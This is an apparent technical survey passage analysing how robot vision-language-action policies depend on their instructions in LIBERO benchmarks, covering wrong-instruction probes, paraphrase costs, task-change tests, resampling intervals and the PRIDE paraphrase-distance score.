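Here "correct" is the success rate with the training instruction and "wrong" is the success rate with the other task's instruction. On Spatial, the original OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of trials with the correct instruction and 2.4% with the wrong one, so its language share is (85.6 − 2.4) / 85.6, or about 97%. Dividing by the correct rate allows comparison between policies of different strength. On Long, for example, OpenVLA's success rate fell by only 55 points with the wrong instruction, but that took it to zero.

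The table gives each language share, with the correct and wrong success rates in brackets. Most rates come from 250 trials each, but those for Long and for π0.5 on Object come from 100 each.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97% (85.6, 2.4) | 99% (87.6, 1.2) | 100% (76.0, 0.0) | 100% (55.0, 0.0) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23% (96.8, 74.4) | 2% (98.0, 96.4) | 100% (100.0, 0.0) | 8% (95.0, 87.0) |
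| π0.5 | 27% (98.8, 72.4) | 67% (98.0, 32.0) | 100% (97.2, 0.0) | 39% (95.0, 58.0) |

All three policies fell to zero success on Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task. Their results on the other suites differed widely. OpenVLA-OFT fetched the right object in 96.4% of Object trials even though the instruction named the wrong one, while the original OpenVLA did so in 1.2%.

The scene identifies the task on Object, so OpenVLA could have learned to rely on the scene, but it did not. Similarly, Xie and Alanwar added a visual tag identifying the task to every image during fine-tuning, and the policy did not learn to use it. They attribute this to the instruction, which already contained all the information in the tag. When two clues are equally informative in the training data, the data alone do not determine which one a policy will use.

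The share can also vary widely between tasks in the same suite. On Spatial, π0.5 has a share of 27% overall, but its shares for individual tasks range from 0% to 100%. OpenVLA-OFT has a share of −14% for one Spatial task, which means it did better with the wrong instruction. With 25 trials per task, this negative share is probably due to chance.

### When a wrong instruction misleads

Li and colleagues describe the language share as an upper bound on how much of a policy's success requires reading the instruction, because a wrong instruction can mislead a policy as well as deprive it of information. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 10.0% of trials with no instruction and in none with a wrong one. A policy with no instruction may choose the right task by chance, but one that follows an instruction to move the wine bottle will not turn on the stove. The share would be about 90% instead of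 100% if it were calculated from Fang and colleagues' blank test.

The probe also does not show whether a failing policy obeyed the wrong instruction or did nothing useful. Xie and Alanwar addressed this by recording which task the robot completed after they swapped the instruction. In scenes where the layout identified the original task, OpenVLA-OFT never completed the newly instructed one. π0.5 completed it in 28% of trials and completed neither task in 42%, which leaves 30% for the original task. The original success check would have recorded 70% of the π0.5 trials as failures, although the robot followed the new instruction in fewer than half of those.

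Some wrong instructions are also impossible to carry out. Li and colleagues checked whether each scene contained everything the wrong instruction required. On Spatial and Goal, it always did. On Object, four of the ten wrong instructions named a target missing from the scene. Excluding those four hardly changed the shares, which were then 1% for OpenVLA-OFT and 98% for OpenVLA.

On Long, a policy could not carry out any of the wrong instructions, because each task has its own scene. The shares for that suite therefore measure how often a policy stops doing the usual task when it receives an impossible request. OpenVLA-OFT still did the usual task in 87.0% of trials, and OpenVLA never completed it. A policy might behave differently if it could carry out the instruction.

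### Why findings on language neglect conflict

The language shares explain much of the disagreement between the LIBERO extensions. *LIBERO-Plus* based its claim that policies ignore language largely on OpenVLA-OFT's results on Object, where that policy's language share is 2%. The nonsense test by Zhou and colleagues also used an Object task. LIBERO-Para, which found large paraphrase costs, uses only Goal, where all three policies that Li and colleagues probed have a share of 100%. Whether a VLA neglects language or depends on it varies with the suite and the policy, so an average over all four suites can conceal either.

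Li and colleagues write that the claim "VLAs ignore language" can be true of a checkpoint (a trained network) on one suite and false of the same checkpoint on another. Their results for π0.5 support this, because a single network produced shares from 27% to 100%, but their results for OpenVLA-OFT do not, because they tested a separately trained network on each suite. Xie and Alanwar provide the missing evidence with a single policy trained on both kinds of scene. It carried out the instructed task in 98% of trials where only the instruction identified the task and in 0% of trials where the layout identified it.

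The shares also weaken the argument in *LIBERO-Plus* against keyword matching. If a policy can complete a task without its instruction, replacing the keywords will have little effect on its performance, whether or not it would otherwise have matched them. Only results from tasks that require the instruction can be evidence against keyword matching, so the paper needed to examine Goal separately.

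The difference between the policies remains unexplained. As Hou and Zhao point out, a policy can succeed without language when each layout has only one task, but it could still use it. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT share the same underlying model and training data, yet their shares on Object are 99% and 2%. OpenVLA-OFT also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist and readings of the arm's position, and it produces movements differently. Li and colleagues' comparison cannot show which of these differences matters.

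### How the language share limits the paraphrase cost

A policy that hardly needs its instruction cannot lose much when a tester rewords it. To derive the limit, let C be the success rate with the correct training instruction, W the rate with a wrong instruction and P the rate with a paraphrase. Multiplying the language share by C gives

share × C = C − W.

The paraphrase cost is C − P. If the policy does at least as well with a paraphrase as with another task's instruction, then P ≥ W, and so

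paraphrase cost ≤ C − W = share × C.

For OpenVLA-OFT on Object, the limit is 98.0 − 96.4 = 1.6 points. A small drop under paraphrasing on that suite is therefore no evidence that the policy handles new wording well. For OpenVLA on Spatial, the limit is 83.2 points, so a paraphrase test there could reveal a serious weakness.

The assumption that P ≥ W seems safe for ordinary paraphrases, but it can fail if the new wording disrupts the policy more than a familiar wrong instruction does. The distracting clauses in LIBERO-MOR may be an example, since they lowered OpenVLA-OFT's performance much more than wrong instructions did on any suite except Goal. If a paraphrase lowers performance by more than the limit, a tester has reason to suspect that the instruction's length or format is disrupting the policy.

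When the share is high, paraphrasing can lower success a lot, but it does not necessarily do so. A perfectly competent system would have a share of 100% on Goal, because it would always do what the wrong instruction asked, yet its success would not drop with paraphrases. The three real policies also have a share of 100% on Goal, but their success there drops by 7.2 to 36.8 points with paraphrases. On Object, π0.5 has a share of 67% and could have lost up to 66 points, but its success was 1 point higher with paraphrases than with the training instructions, a difference easily explained by chance.

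Across the twelve combinations of policy and suite, Li and colleagues found costs clearly above zero only where the share was at least 97%. When they pooled all three policies, individual tasks with higher shares also tended to have higher costs (rank correlation 0.48). Within π0.5 alone, the correlation was only 0.18, which could easily be chance.

### Shortcuts that use the instruction

A high share does not show that a policy understands its instruction. Text researchers met a similar problem with *partial-input baselines*, models that receive only part of the input in both training and testing, like the vision-only model in *LangForce*. If such a model does well, the test contains a shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) warns that a test may still contain shortcuts when the model does badly, because some are visible only in the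 full input.

Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for entailment models, which judge how the first sentence, the premise, relates to the second. They copied each pair three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the label itself, such as "Entailment". Because each second sentence now appeared with all three labels, a model that saw only that sentence could do no better than chance, while a model that also saw the premise could score perfectly by copying it, without understanding either sentence.

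The ten Goal instructions could work the same way. A policy that had learned them only as codes would succeed with the correct instruction and fail with a wrong one, so its language share would be 100%.

Feng and colleagues also found shortcuts of this kind in the unaltered SNLI data. A classifier based on BERT was right 70.1% of the time when it was given only the second sentence. When they added just the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, so it correctly labeled about 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. For example, adding the noun "camera" led it to label "The young boy is crying" correctly as a contradiction. The most similar training examples paired premises about people smiling at a camera with sentences about crying.

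A robot policy might use its instruction only to match keywords, for example by putting the wine bottle on the rack whenever it detects the word "rack". The wrong-instruction probe would not expose this, because the probe replaces the whole sentence. A paraphrase such as "put the wine bottle on the holder" could expose it, because it removes the word "rack" and keeps the task the same.

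## Using task changes as a separate test

The wrong-instruction probe keeps the original success check, so it can show that a policy stopped doing the old task but not that it did the new one. A task-change test pairs a new instruction with a success check for the new task. Robots need to pass this kind of test as well as paraphrase tests, because people ask for different things in the same kitchen.

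### LangGap's tasks and results

Hou and Zhao built LangGap by writing additional tasks for layouts from LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Goal suites. Each new task starts from the same state as an original one and has its own success check. They kept only the tasks that passed their simulator checks, which left 28 in Spatial, 22 in Object and 9 in Goal. They then tested π0.5 in 20 trials of each of these 59 tasks and of LIBERO's 40 original ones, which produced the success rates mentioned earlier of 93.8% on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

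Each new task changes one of four parts of the instruction.

| Part changed | Example | New tasks | π0.5's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The bowl becomes the ramekin | 38 | 223 of 760 (29.3%) |
| Target place | "On the plate" becomes "on the stove" | 13 | 0 of 260 (0%) |
| Spatial description | The bowl right of the ramekin becomes the bowl right of the plate | 5 | 11 of 100 (11.0%) |
| Drawer action | Moving the bowl becomes opening a drawer | 3 | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |

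Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5 ignores the target place more than any other part of the instruction. The lack of any successes with changed targets is clear enough for these 13 tasks, but comparing it with the result for changed objects is misleading because the two kinds of change are distributed differently across suites. Twelve of the 13 target changes are in Spatial, where π0.5 also succeeded in only 3 of 160 trials with changed objects. Its successes with changed objects came almost entirely from Goal (33.8% success rate) and Object (37.7%). Within Spatial, the success rates for the two kinds of change differ by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. The suite may therefore affect success more than which words changed.

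### The ceiling for a policy that ignores language

Putting several tasks in each scene limits how well a policy can do without reading the instruction. If k tasks share a scene, a policy that ignores language has an average success rate of at most 1/k over them, by the same argument that gave a 10% ceiling for LIBERO's ten Goal tasks. With four tasks, the ceiling is 25%.

The ceiling applies only to the average over all the tasks in the scene, including the original. A policy that always does the original task scores up to 100% on that task and 0% on the others. An average above 1/k shows that the policy uses its instructions, but a policy that uses them can still average below 1/k if it attempts the right tasks and often fails to complete them.

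By the same reasoning, the ceiling for a whole suite is the number of layouts divided by the number of tasks. Hou and Zhao do not report these ceilings, but their figures are enough to calculate them.

| Suite | Layouts | Original and new tasks | Ceiling without language | π0.5's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 10 | 38 | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Object | 10 | 32 | 31.3% | 57.2% |
| Goal | 1 | 19 | 5.3% | 65.3% |

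π0.5 barely exceeds the ceiling in Spatial but is far above it in the other two suites. The result for Object is especially informative. π0.5 completed the original task in every Object trial that asked for it, so a version that ignored language would have kept doing the original tasks and never completed a new one. Its 166 successes on the new Object tasks must therefore have depended on the words. Hou and Zhao's statement that current VLAs "largely ignore language instructions" fits π0.5's behaviour in Spatial much better than its behaviour in Object or Goal.

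### Movements the policy never learned

Failures on the new tasks are harder to interpret than successes, because the policy may never have learned the movement.

In the three drawer tasks, π0.5 opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 trials, the top drawer in 6 and the bottom drawer in none. In LIBERO's Goal suite, one task is to open the middle drawer and another is to open the top drawer and put the bowl inside, but no task involves the bottom drawer and no instruction mentions it. The success rates therefore fit two explanations. π0.5 may have failed with the bottom drawer because it hadn't been trained to open one at that height, or because it couldn't link the phrase "bottom drawer" to the right drawer.

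Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this difficulty in LIBERO-PRO by using only actions and objects from the training data in their changed tasks, but the policies still failed. On the task that replaced "put the bowl on the stove", OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded and π0.5 succeeded in 4% of trials, although π0.5 had scored 98% on both the original task and its paraphrases. However, the objects added to these scenes may have caused some of the failures.

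In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues combined two familiar tasks. A policy could put the bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but it consistently failed when instructed to do both in sequence. They take this as evidence that the policy does not understand the tasks. A simpler possible explanation is that no demonstration showed how to turn the knob from the state the first task ends in. The demonstrations of turning on the stove begin with the arm in its usual starting position and the bowl elsewhere. Once the policy has placed the bowl, the arm is in a different position and the bowl is on the stove.

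The recordings from the goal-replacement test in *LIBERO-Plus*, where success fell almost to zero, are better evidence that policies disregard the request. The paper illustrates five of these trials, and in all five the robot carried out the original task. In two of them, the robot fetched alphabet soup instead of the requested butter. Picking up butter is one of the suite's original tasks, so the training data included that skill, although in a different layout. The paper calls this behaviour typical but does not count how often it occurred.

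### Counting the old task and the new one

Fang and colleagues made those counts on LIBERO-CF, the benchmark they introduced in *When Vision Overrides Language*. It contains 50 new tasks in LIBERO layouts, and they ran 50 trials of each. Fifteen tasks use objects that were only background in the Spatial suite, ten use different objects in the Object suite, ten are long tasks with new targets, and fifteen use objects that never appeared during fine-tuning.

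For each trial, they recorded whether the gripper touched the named object and whether the robot completed the new task. They also recorded whether the gripper touched the object from the task that the policy had learned in that layout, and whether the robot completed that task. The table gives averages over the four groups of tasks. X-VLA is a smaller policy, with 0.9 billion parameters.

| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Touched the old object | Completed the old task |
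|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

π0.5 failed the new task in 86.8% of trials. It had touched the named object in 17.6% of all trials without finishing the task, so trouble with grasping or carrying that object can explain only about a fifth of the failures. In most of the others, the robot did the old task. OpenVLA-OFT did the old task even more consistently. π0's failures are less clear, since it completed neither task in at least 45% of trials.

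Completing the old task is strong evidence that the request had too little influence, but a policy that understood the request might also fall back on a familiar movement if it had no suitable one. The experiment described earlier helps separate these explanations because Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the Spatial layouts without changing the required movements. Average success doubled from 20% to 40%, and π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, which suggests that π0.5 could already perform a workable movement in many of the trials it had been failing. Untrained movements remain a plausible cause of its failures in the remaining 45.6% of trials.

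Fang and colleagues also found a way to give the instruction more influence without further training. At each step, they ran the policy once with the instruction and once without it, and exaggerated the difference between the two proposed movements:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

The policy moves normally when ω is 1. Raising ω to 1.5 for π0.5 increased the share of trials in which it touched the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%, so the same network could reach more of the requested objects than its ordinary behaviour suggested. But its success on the new tasks rose by only 3.6 points, while its success on the old ones fell by 17.4. Many trials therefore went from completing the wrong task to completing neither, and a tester who recorded only the fall in old-task success would have overestimated the improvement.

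Interference from the old task also varies with the kind of request. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of one task in each scene and a single demonstration of each alternative. In a scene with same-shaped cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, most of the demonstrations were of the Coke. When asked for the Sprite or Fanta, the robot went for the wrong can in only 1 of 20 trials. In a scene with three identical cups, most of the demonstrations were of the middle one, and the robot took that cup in 15 of 20 trials when asked for the left or right one. Each instruction had only ten trials, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

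Scores also depend heavily on which new tasks the tester chooses. When the instruction named a different object in a Spatial layout, π0.5 succeeded in 1.9% of trials in LangGap and 24.4% in LIBERO-CF. In Object layouts, LangGap's rate was higher, at 37.7% compared with 5.8% in LIBERO-CF. Neither paper explains this reversal, but Hou and Zhao report that success on individual object changes ranged from 0% to 80%, so a different selection could produce a very different average.

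### New tasks made from familiar parts

Requesting a task that the policy has already learned in the same scene can reduce doubt about untrained movements. LIBERO's Goal suite allows this because its ten tasks share a layout. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) gave policies the instruction for another Goal task and checked whether they completed the original task or the new one. Two versions of SmolVLA, a small VLA, performed the new task, so they can switch tasks when they have learned both the movement and the sentence. However, a policy that had learned each sentence only as a code for its task would also pass.

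Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, made a harder test by recombining the parts of familiar tasks. Six of the Goal tasks involve putting an object somewhere, with three objects and five destinations in all. For example, the training data include a robot putting the wine bottle on the rack and the bowl on the stove, but never the wine bottle on the stove. Yang and colleagues chose five new object-destination pairs before testing any policy, leaving out pairs that might be physically awkward. They reused the wording of the original instructions, kept the scene and wrote a new goal for each task. They ran 150 trials of each new task and recorded which task the robot completed first. π0-FAST is a variant of π0 that represents movements as tokens.

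| Policy | Success on the six original tasks | Completed the new task | Did an old task with the same object | Did an old task with the same destination | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.4% | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| π0-FAST | 88.8% | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% | 34.5% |
| π0 | 94.6% | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% | 38.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1% | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% | 33.2% |

π0.5 put the wine bottle on the stove in 77.3% of trials, so its failure on every changed target in LangGap does not reflect a general inability to follow a new destination. The errors are informative too. When a robot did an old task, it was nearly always one that shared the object or the destination with the instruction, so the words had some influence even in these failures.

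Yang and colleagues suggest that the policies use the camera image as a substitute for the instruction. This explanation fits a trial in which π0.5 correctly picked up the wine bottle and then put it on the rack, because the view of a gripper holding the bottle resembles the demonstrations that end at the rack or the cabinet. The explanation fits π0 less well, because π0 often chose an old task with the right destination but the wrong object, even though all the tasks look the same before the robot picks anything up. Matching a keyword such as "stove" would explain that error better.

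These policies had practised every part of the new tasks, but not the full sequence, so they could still fail at the transition between parts. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) provides evidence that such failures often have another cause. The researcher averaged a policy's internal activity at the words of the instruction over demonstrations of a task. When the researcher blended the averages from two tasks and fed the result back into the policy, it could combine their skills in a new task. A policy may therefore fail a new instruction even though it can make the movements that the task requires.

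### Rules for designing a task-change test

These results support five rules for anyone writing such a test.

- Keep the scene fixed. If removing the old target would help to explain the failures, run that as a second condition with the same instructions, so that the two success rates are comparable.
- Write a success check that the old task cannot satisfy. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, and then asked for only the apple. The robot added the banana in 8 of 10 trials. A check that the apple was on the tray would have passed all ten.
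- Prefer tasks that the system can already do, and measure its success on the original tasks in the same set-up. In LangGap, π0 succeeded on 8.6% of the new tasks but also on only 48.3% of the original ones, whereas Fang and colleagues measured 94.2% for π0 on the original tasks. Something in LangGap's set-up probably hampered π0 whatever the instruction was.
- Record which task the robot performed, including the destination and, where it matters, the order of the steps. Contact with the named object is too lenient by itself, since it would count π0.5 as following the instruction when it put the wine bottle on the rack instead of the stove. In *From Intention to Execution*, a different group, Fang and colleagues, found that even Octo, an older policy not built on a vision-language model, moved towards the correct object more than half the time.
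- Report the result separately from paraphrase scores. The two versions of SmolVLA that switched tasks in the test by Ide and colleagues did worse when the researchers added two ordinary words that left the task unchanged, and in one case such words cut success by 76 points.

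## Measuring and locating paraphrase failures

The difference in success rate between original and paraphrased instructions can mislead in two ways. Something besides the wording may have changed between the two sets of trials, or the difference may be no larger than the one between two runs with identical instructions. Even a reliable difference does not explain why the robot failed, because the success check records only the outcome.

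### Paired trials and repeated baselines

LIBERO supplies 50 fixed starting states for each task, and some are harder than others. Li and colleagues therefore ran each policy from the same starting states with both instructions. If b starting states lead to success only with the training instruction and c only with the paraphrase, then over n pairs

paraphrase cost = (b − c) / n.

Starting states with the same outcome under both wordings cancel out when one success rate is subtracted from the other. In a hypothetical test of 100 pairs, 12 succeed only with the original wording (b = 12) and 2 succeed only with the paraphrase (c = 2). The success rate is therefore 10 percentage points lower with the paraphrase, with a standard error of about 3.6 points. Two independent sets of 100 trials with success rates of 95% and 85% would show the same drop, with a standard error of about 4.2 points.

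Repeating a test under identical conditions can give different results. OpenVLA-OFT has no deliberate randomness, yet two runs with the same settings and the same 500 starting states differed in 21 trials. Li and colleagues attribute this to low-precision arithmetic, which can round differently when the graphics processor is busy. At that rate of disagreement, a test with 500 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2.6 points and will often miss smaller ones.

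A bug provided another estimate of the noise. The test program sometimes ran the ordinary policy instead of an experimental method, which gave the researchers extra baseline runs. These differed from the original runs by 0.8 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 points for OpenVLA. On the Long suite, two baseline runs of OpenVLA with 100 trials each had success rates of 50% and 55%. Other testers can estimate this noise by running the training instruction twice.

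Paired comparisons cannot reveal a fault that affects both halves of each pair. When Li and colleagues first ran OpenVLA on Spatial, it succeeded in 30% of 20 trials, although its published rate is 84.7%. The cause was a modified software library that OpenVLA-OFT needs. It had the same version number as the standard library but changed how the network processed its input, without visibly harming OpenVLA-OFT's performance. With the standard library, OpenVLA scored 85.6%. Any drop in success from paraphrasing measured on the faulty version could not have exceeded 30 percentage points, so it makes sense to reproduce the published score before testing paraphrases.

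LIBERO-MOR needs a similar check, because something in its setup may have lowered every score on altered tasks. Chen and colleagues matched each altered trial with an unaltered one, but one could also run the unchanged instruction through the software that applies the disturbances to see whether that software lowers success by itself.

### Intervals that resample tasks

To measure the uncertainty in their estimate, Li and colleagues drew pairs at random from their results, with replacement, and recalculated the estimate 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recalculated values form an interval. This method treats the ten tasks in a suite as fixed, so it does not show how much the estimate would vary with other tasks or wordings.

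The effect of rewording varied greatly between tasks. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 72% to 16% on one Spatial task but rose from 84% to 92% on another. The researchers therefore calculated a second set of intervals by drawing ten tasks at random, again with replacement, and then drawing trials within each. Because each paraphrase belongs to one task, drawing tasks at random also varies the wordings.

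| Policy and suite | Paraphrase cost | Interval from resampling trials | Interval from resampling tasks and trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 38.0 | 31.2 to 44.8 | 21.6 to 53.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 10.4 | 6.8 to 14.4 | 3.6 to 20.0 |
| π0.5, Goal | 7.2 | 3.2 to 11.2 | 1.6 to 14.4 |

All three performance drops remain above zero, but the wider intervals do not support ranking π0.5 above OpenVLA-OFT. Adding tasks and paraphrases would reduce this uncertainty much more than running more trials of the same ten tasks.

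### Costs across policies and suites

In each trial, Li and colleagues used one of three paraphrases of the task's instruction throughout. The next table gives the drops in performance in percentage points, with intervals from resampling trials in brackets.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 38.0 (31.2 to 44.8) | 15.6 (9.2 to 22.4) | 36.8 (29.6 to 44.0) | 19.0 (6.0 to 32.0) |
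| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) | 1.6 (−0.4 to 4.0) | 10.4 (6.8 to 14.4) | 3.0 (−2.0 to 8.0) |
| π0.5 | 1.2 (−1.2 to 3.6) | −1.0 (−5.0 to 2.0) | 7.2 (3.2 to 11.2) | 4.0 (0.0 to 9.0) |

The low costs for OpenVLA-OFT outside Goal are poor evidence of robustness, because the language share limits how much a paraphrase can cost. Li and colleagues therefore also divided each cost by the amount of success that depended on the instruction:

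fraction lost = (C − P) / (C − W),

where C, P and W are again the success rates with the correct training instruction, a paraphrase and a wrong instruction. On Goal, paraphrasing removed 48% of this success for OpenVLA, 10% for OpenVLA-OFT and 7% for π0.5. All three policies needed the instruction for all their success there, so the newer two really do cope better with these paraphrases. The comparison does not explain why, because they differ from OpenVLA in several ways.

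### LIBERO-Para's results

Kim and colleagues tested seven policy configurations on LIBERO-Para, running each of the 4,092 paraphrases with five random seeds. For one configuration, they froze the vision-language part of π0.5 during fine-tuning and trained only the part that generates movements. VLA-Adapter is a 0.6-billion-parameter policy with no earlier robot training, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is a policy with 4.7 billion parameters. In the table, "name kept" includes paraphrases that add a word to the object's name, such as "gas stove".

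| Policy | Training instruction | All paraphrases | Cost | Object name kept | Object name replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 | 89.4% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 | 88.5% | 56.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 | 90.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal only | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 | 90.0% | 41.7% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 | 80.2% | 46.1% |
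| π0.5, frozen | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 | 50.0% | 30.2% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 | 66.2% | 29.1% |

Every policy did worse when a paraphrase replaced the object's name. The name change explains most of OpenVLA-OFT's loss. The version trained on Goal lost 7.9 points when the name stayed the same and a further 48.3 when it changed. Kim and colleagues point out that the Goal instructions always use the same name for each object, so fine-tuning doesn't teach a policy to connect "stove" with "range". Training on four suites instead of one made almost no difference, probably because it added tasks without adding other names for the same objects.

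Kim and colleagues' description of object names as the main bottleneck fits some policies better than others. VLA-Adapter lost 32.0 points even when the name was kept. The frozen version of π0.5 lost 28.6 points when the name was kept and only 19.8 more when it was replaced, so other wording changes hurt that policy's performance more.

The hardest kind of action wording also varied between policies. On average, the policies did worst with questions and hints, but both versions of OpenVLA-OFT did worst with coordination, as in "Go to the stove and turn it on", and succeeded in about half of those trials. Coordination puts an extra clause before the real request. The distracting clauses in LIBERO-MOR almost eliminated OpenVLA-OFT's success, so extra clauses may disrupt this policy even when they are easy to understand.

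With 20,460 trials for each policy, random variation between trials has little effect on the overall rates. But the trials cover only ten tasks, and Kim and colleagues report no intervals that account for this. Policies only a few points apart could easily rank differently on other tasks.

A second group has repeated part of the test. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports 46.8% for VLA-Adapter on the same paraphrases, almost exactly the original figure, and 73.6% for a separately trained π0.5. It adds SmolVLA, which fell from 72.0% to 4.5%, a drop of 67.5 points that is larger than any in the original study.

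### Reconciling the two costs for OpenVLA-OFT

The split by object name helps explain why paraphrases lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 33.2 points in LIBERO-Para but by only 10.4 on Goal in the test by Li and colleagues, whose paraphrases kept every object reference. Both groups used the same downloadable network, so differences in training cannot explain the gap.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded with 89.6% of Li and colleagues' paraphrases and 90.0% of the LIBERO-Para paraphrases that kept the object's name. The results for π0.5 were nearly as close, at 90.0% and 88.5%, and again both groups used the same released network.

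The results probably match more closely than they should, given how the tests differ. The part of LIBERO-Para that keeps the names includes questions and hints, which should make it harder, while Li and colleagues' annotator rejected the paraphrases used in about a fifth of their Goal trials. They also used only 30 paraphrases on Goal, compared with 1,965 in that part of LIBERO-Para. Still, the two studies do not disagree about how well OpenVLA-OFT handles rewording, because one measured mostly new sentence forms and verbs and the other added new nouns. A developer who expects users to call the stove a "range" should pay more attention to the larger drop in performance.

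### The types of rewording that hurt OpenVLA

Li and colleagues also compared paraphrase styles on the Spatial suite, using the original OpenVLA. The last column excludes trials whose paraphrases the annotator rejected.

| Style | Success | Cost | Cost on accepted paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training instruction | 85.6% | – | – |
| Synonym replacement | 70.8% | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| Typing errors | 56.8% | 28.8 | 28.6 |
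| Natural rewording | 47.6% | 38.0 | 35.7 |
| Structural rewrite | 37.6% | 48.0 | 48.8 |

In Li and colleagues' study, synonyms did the least damage and new sentence structures did the most. This seems to contradict LIBERO-Para because the two studies use "synonym" for different edits. Li and colleagues replaced verbs and other words that do not identify an object, for example changing "pick up" to "retrieve". The damaging synonyms in LIBERO-Para are new names for objects, which Li and colleagues deliberately excluded.

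In the Goal suite, a noun or verb often identifies the task, whereas in the Spatial suite only the bowl's location does. A structural rewrite can move the location phrase to the front of the sentence or separate it from the rest of the request. These rewrites also changed vocabulary.

Kim and colleagues did not test the original OpenVLA, and Li and colleagues did not break down performance losses by paraphrase style for the versions of newer policies that were not trained on paraphrases. A direct comparison would need to test the same policies on the same suite with both sets of edits. Without one, neither ranking supports a general claim that nouns matter more than sentence structure, or the reverse.

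### Consistent and random errors

A paraphrase could make a policy's movements more erratic or push them in the same wrong direction every time. Li and colleagues separated these effects using OpenVLA, which can produce different movements from the same input. At each step, they sampled four movements for one paraphrase and carried out the one closest to the other three. This removes much of the random error but none of the error that all four samples share.

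On Spatial, the procedure raised success with a paraphrase from 47.6% to 58.0%, still 27.6 points below the 85.6% that OpenVLA achieved with the training instruction. Random error therefore accounts for some of the drop in success, but most of it comes from a consistent effect of the new wording. Choosing among the movements produced by three paraphrases worked no better, with 53.2% success, which suggests that the paraphrases cause some of the same errors.

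The effect is also visible before the robot moves. Li and colleagues measured how well OpenVLA predicted the movements in its own training demonstrations. Its average loss was 0.0002 with the training instruction and 2.68 with a paraphrase, which correspond to probabilities of about 99.98% and 7% for a typical correct movement token. The first figure mostly reflects memorisation, but the images were the same in both cases and only the instruction differed.

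### PRIDE, a score weighted by distance

A success rate gives equal credit for success on "carefully turn on the stove" and "Is the range hot yet?", although the second is much further from the training instruction. Kim and colleagues introduced PRIDE, a score that combines two measures of similarity and gives more credit for success on more distant paraphrases.

*Keyword similarity* compares the content words of the original, o₁ to oₙ, with those of the paraphrase, p₁ to pₘ. A program finds the best match for each original word, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and averages the results:

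S_K = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(e(oᵢ), e(pⱼ)).

*Structural similarity* compares the grammar of the two sentences. A parser turns each sentence into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on. The tree edit distance, TED, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one tree into the other. The trees record parts of speech and grammatical relations but not the words themselves. Dividing by the combined number of nodes in the two trees gives

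S_T = 1 − TED / (|T_O| + |T_P|).

The paraphrase distance is then

PD = 1 − (αS_K + (1 − α)S_T),

with α normally set to 0.5. A successful trial earns PD, and a failed one earns 0.

For "turn on the range", Kim and colleagues report a keyword distance of 0.34 and a structural distance of 0.38, so

PD = 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.36.

The keyword figure makes sense if the content words are "turn" and "stove". "Turn" matches itself perfectly, and a similarity of 0.32 between "stove" and its best match gives an average of 0.66. The structural figure of 0.38 is odd, because replacing one noun with another should leave the tree unchanged, and the average structural distance for this kind of paraphrase is only 0.05. Each sentence has four words, so 0.38 corresponds to three edits out of eight nodes. The parser probably analysed "turn on" differently in the two sentences. Without the three edits,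 PD would be 0.17, so a parsing error may have doubled the credit for this sentence.

The published scores need another step that Kim and colleagues do not describe. Their averages for the different kinds of paraphrase imply that a policy that always succeeded would earn only about 0.24 per trial, or 24 on a scale of 100, yet they report 58.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. The most likely explanation is that they divided by the maximum possible credit:

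PRIDE = 100 × Σ(PD × success) / Σ PD.

Their averages give an estimate of about 60 for OpenVLA-OFT with this formula, close to the reported score, but only about 14 without the division. The division also puts PRIDE on the same scale as the success rate, so Kim and colleagues can subtract one from the other.

PRIDE ranks the seven configurations in the same order as their success rates. It mainly shows how much each policy depends on easy paraphrases. VLA-Adapter's score of 36.1 is 22% below its success rate of 46.3%, while π0.5's score of 65.4 is 8.4% below its success rate of 71.4%. But the order can change with α. When keywords receive at least 90% of the weight, X-VLA overtakes the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on four suites, so anyone comparing policies by PRIDE should fix α in advance.

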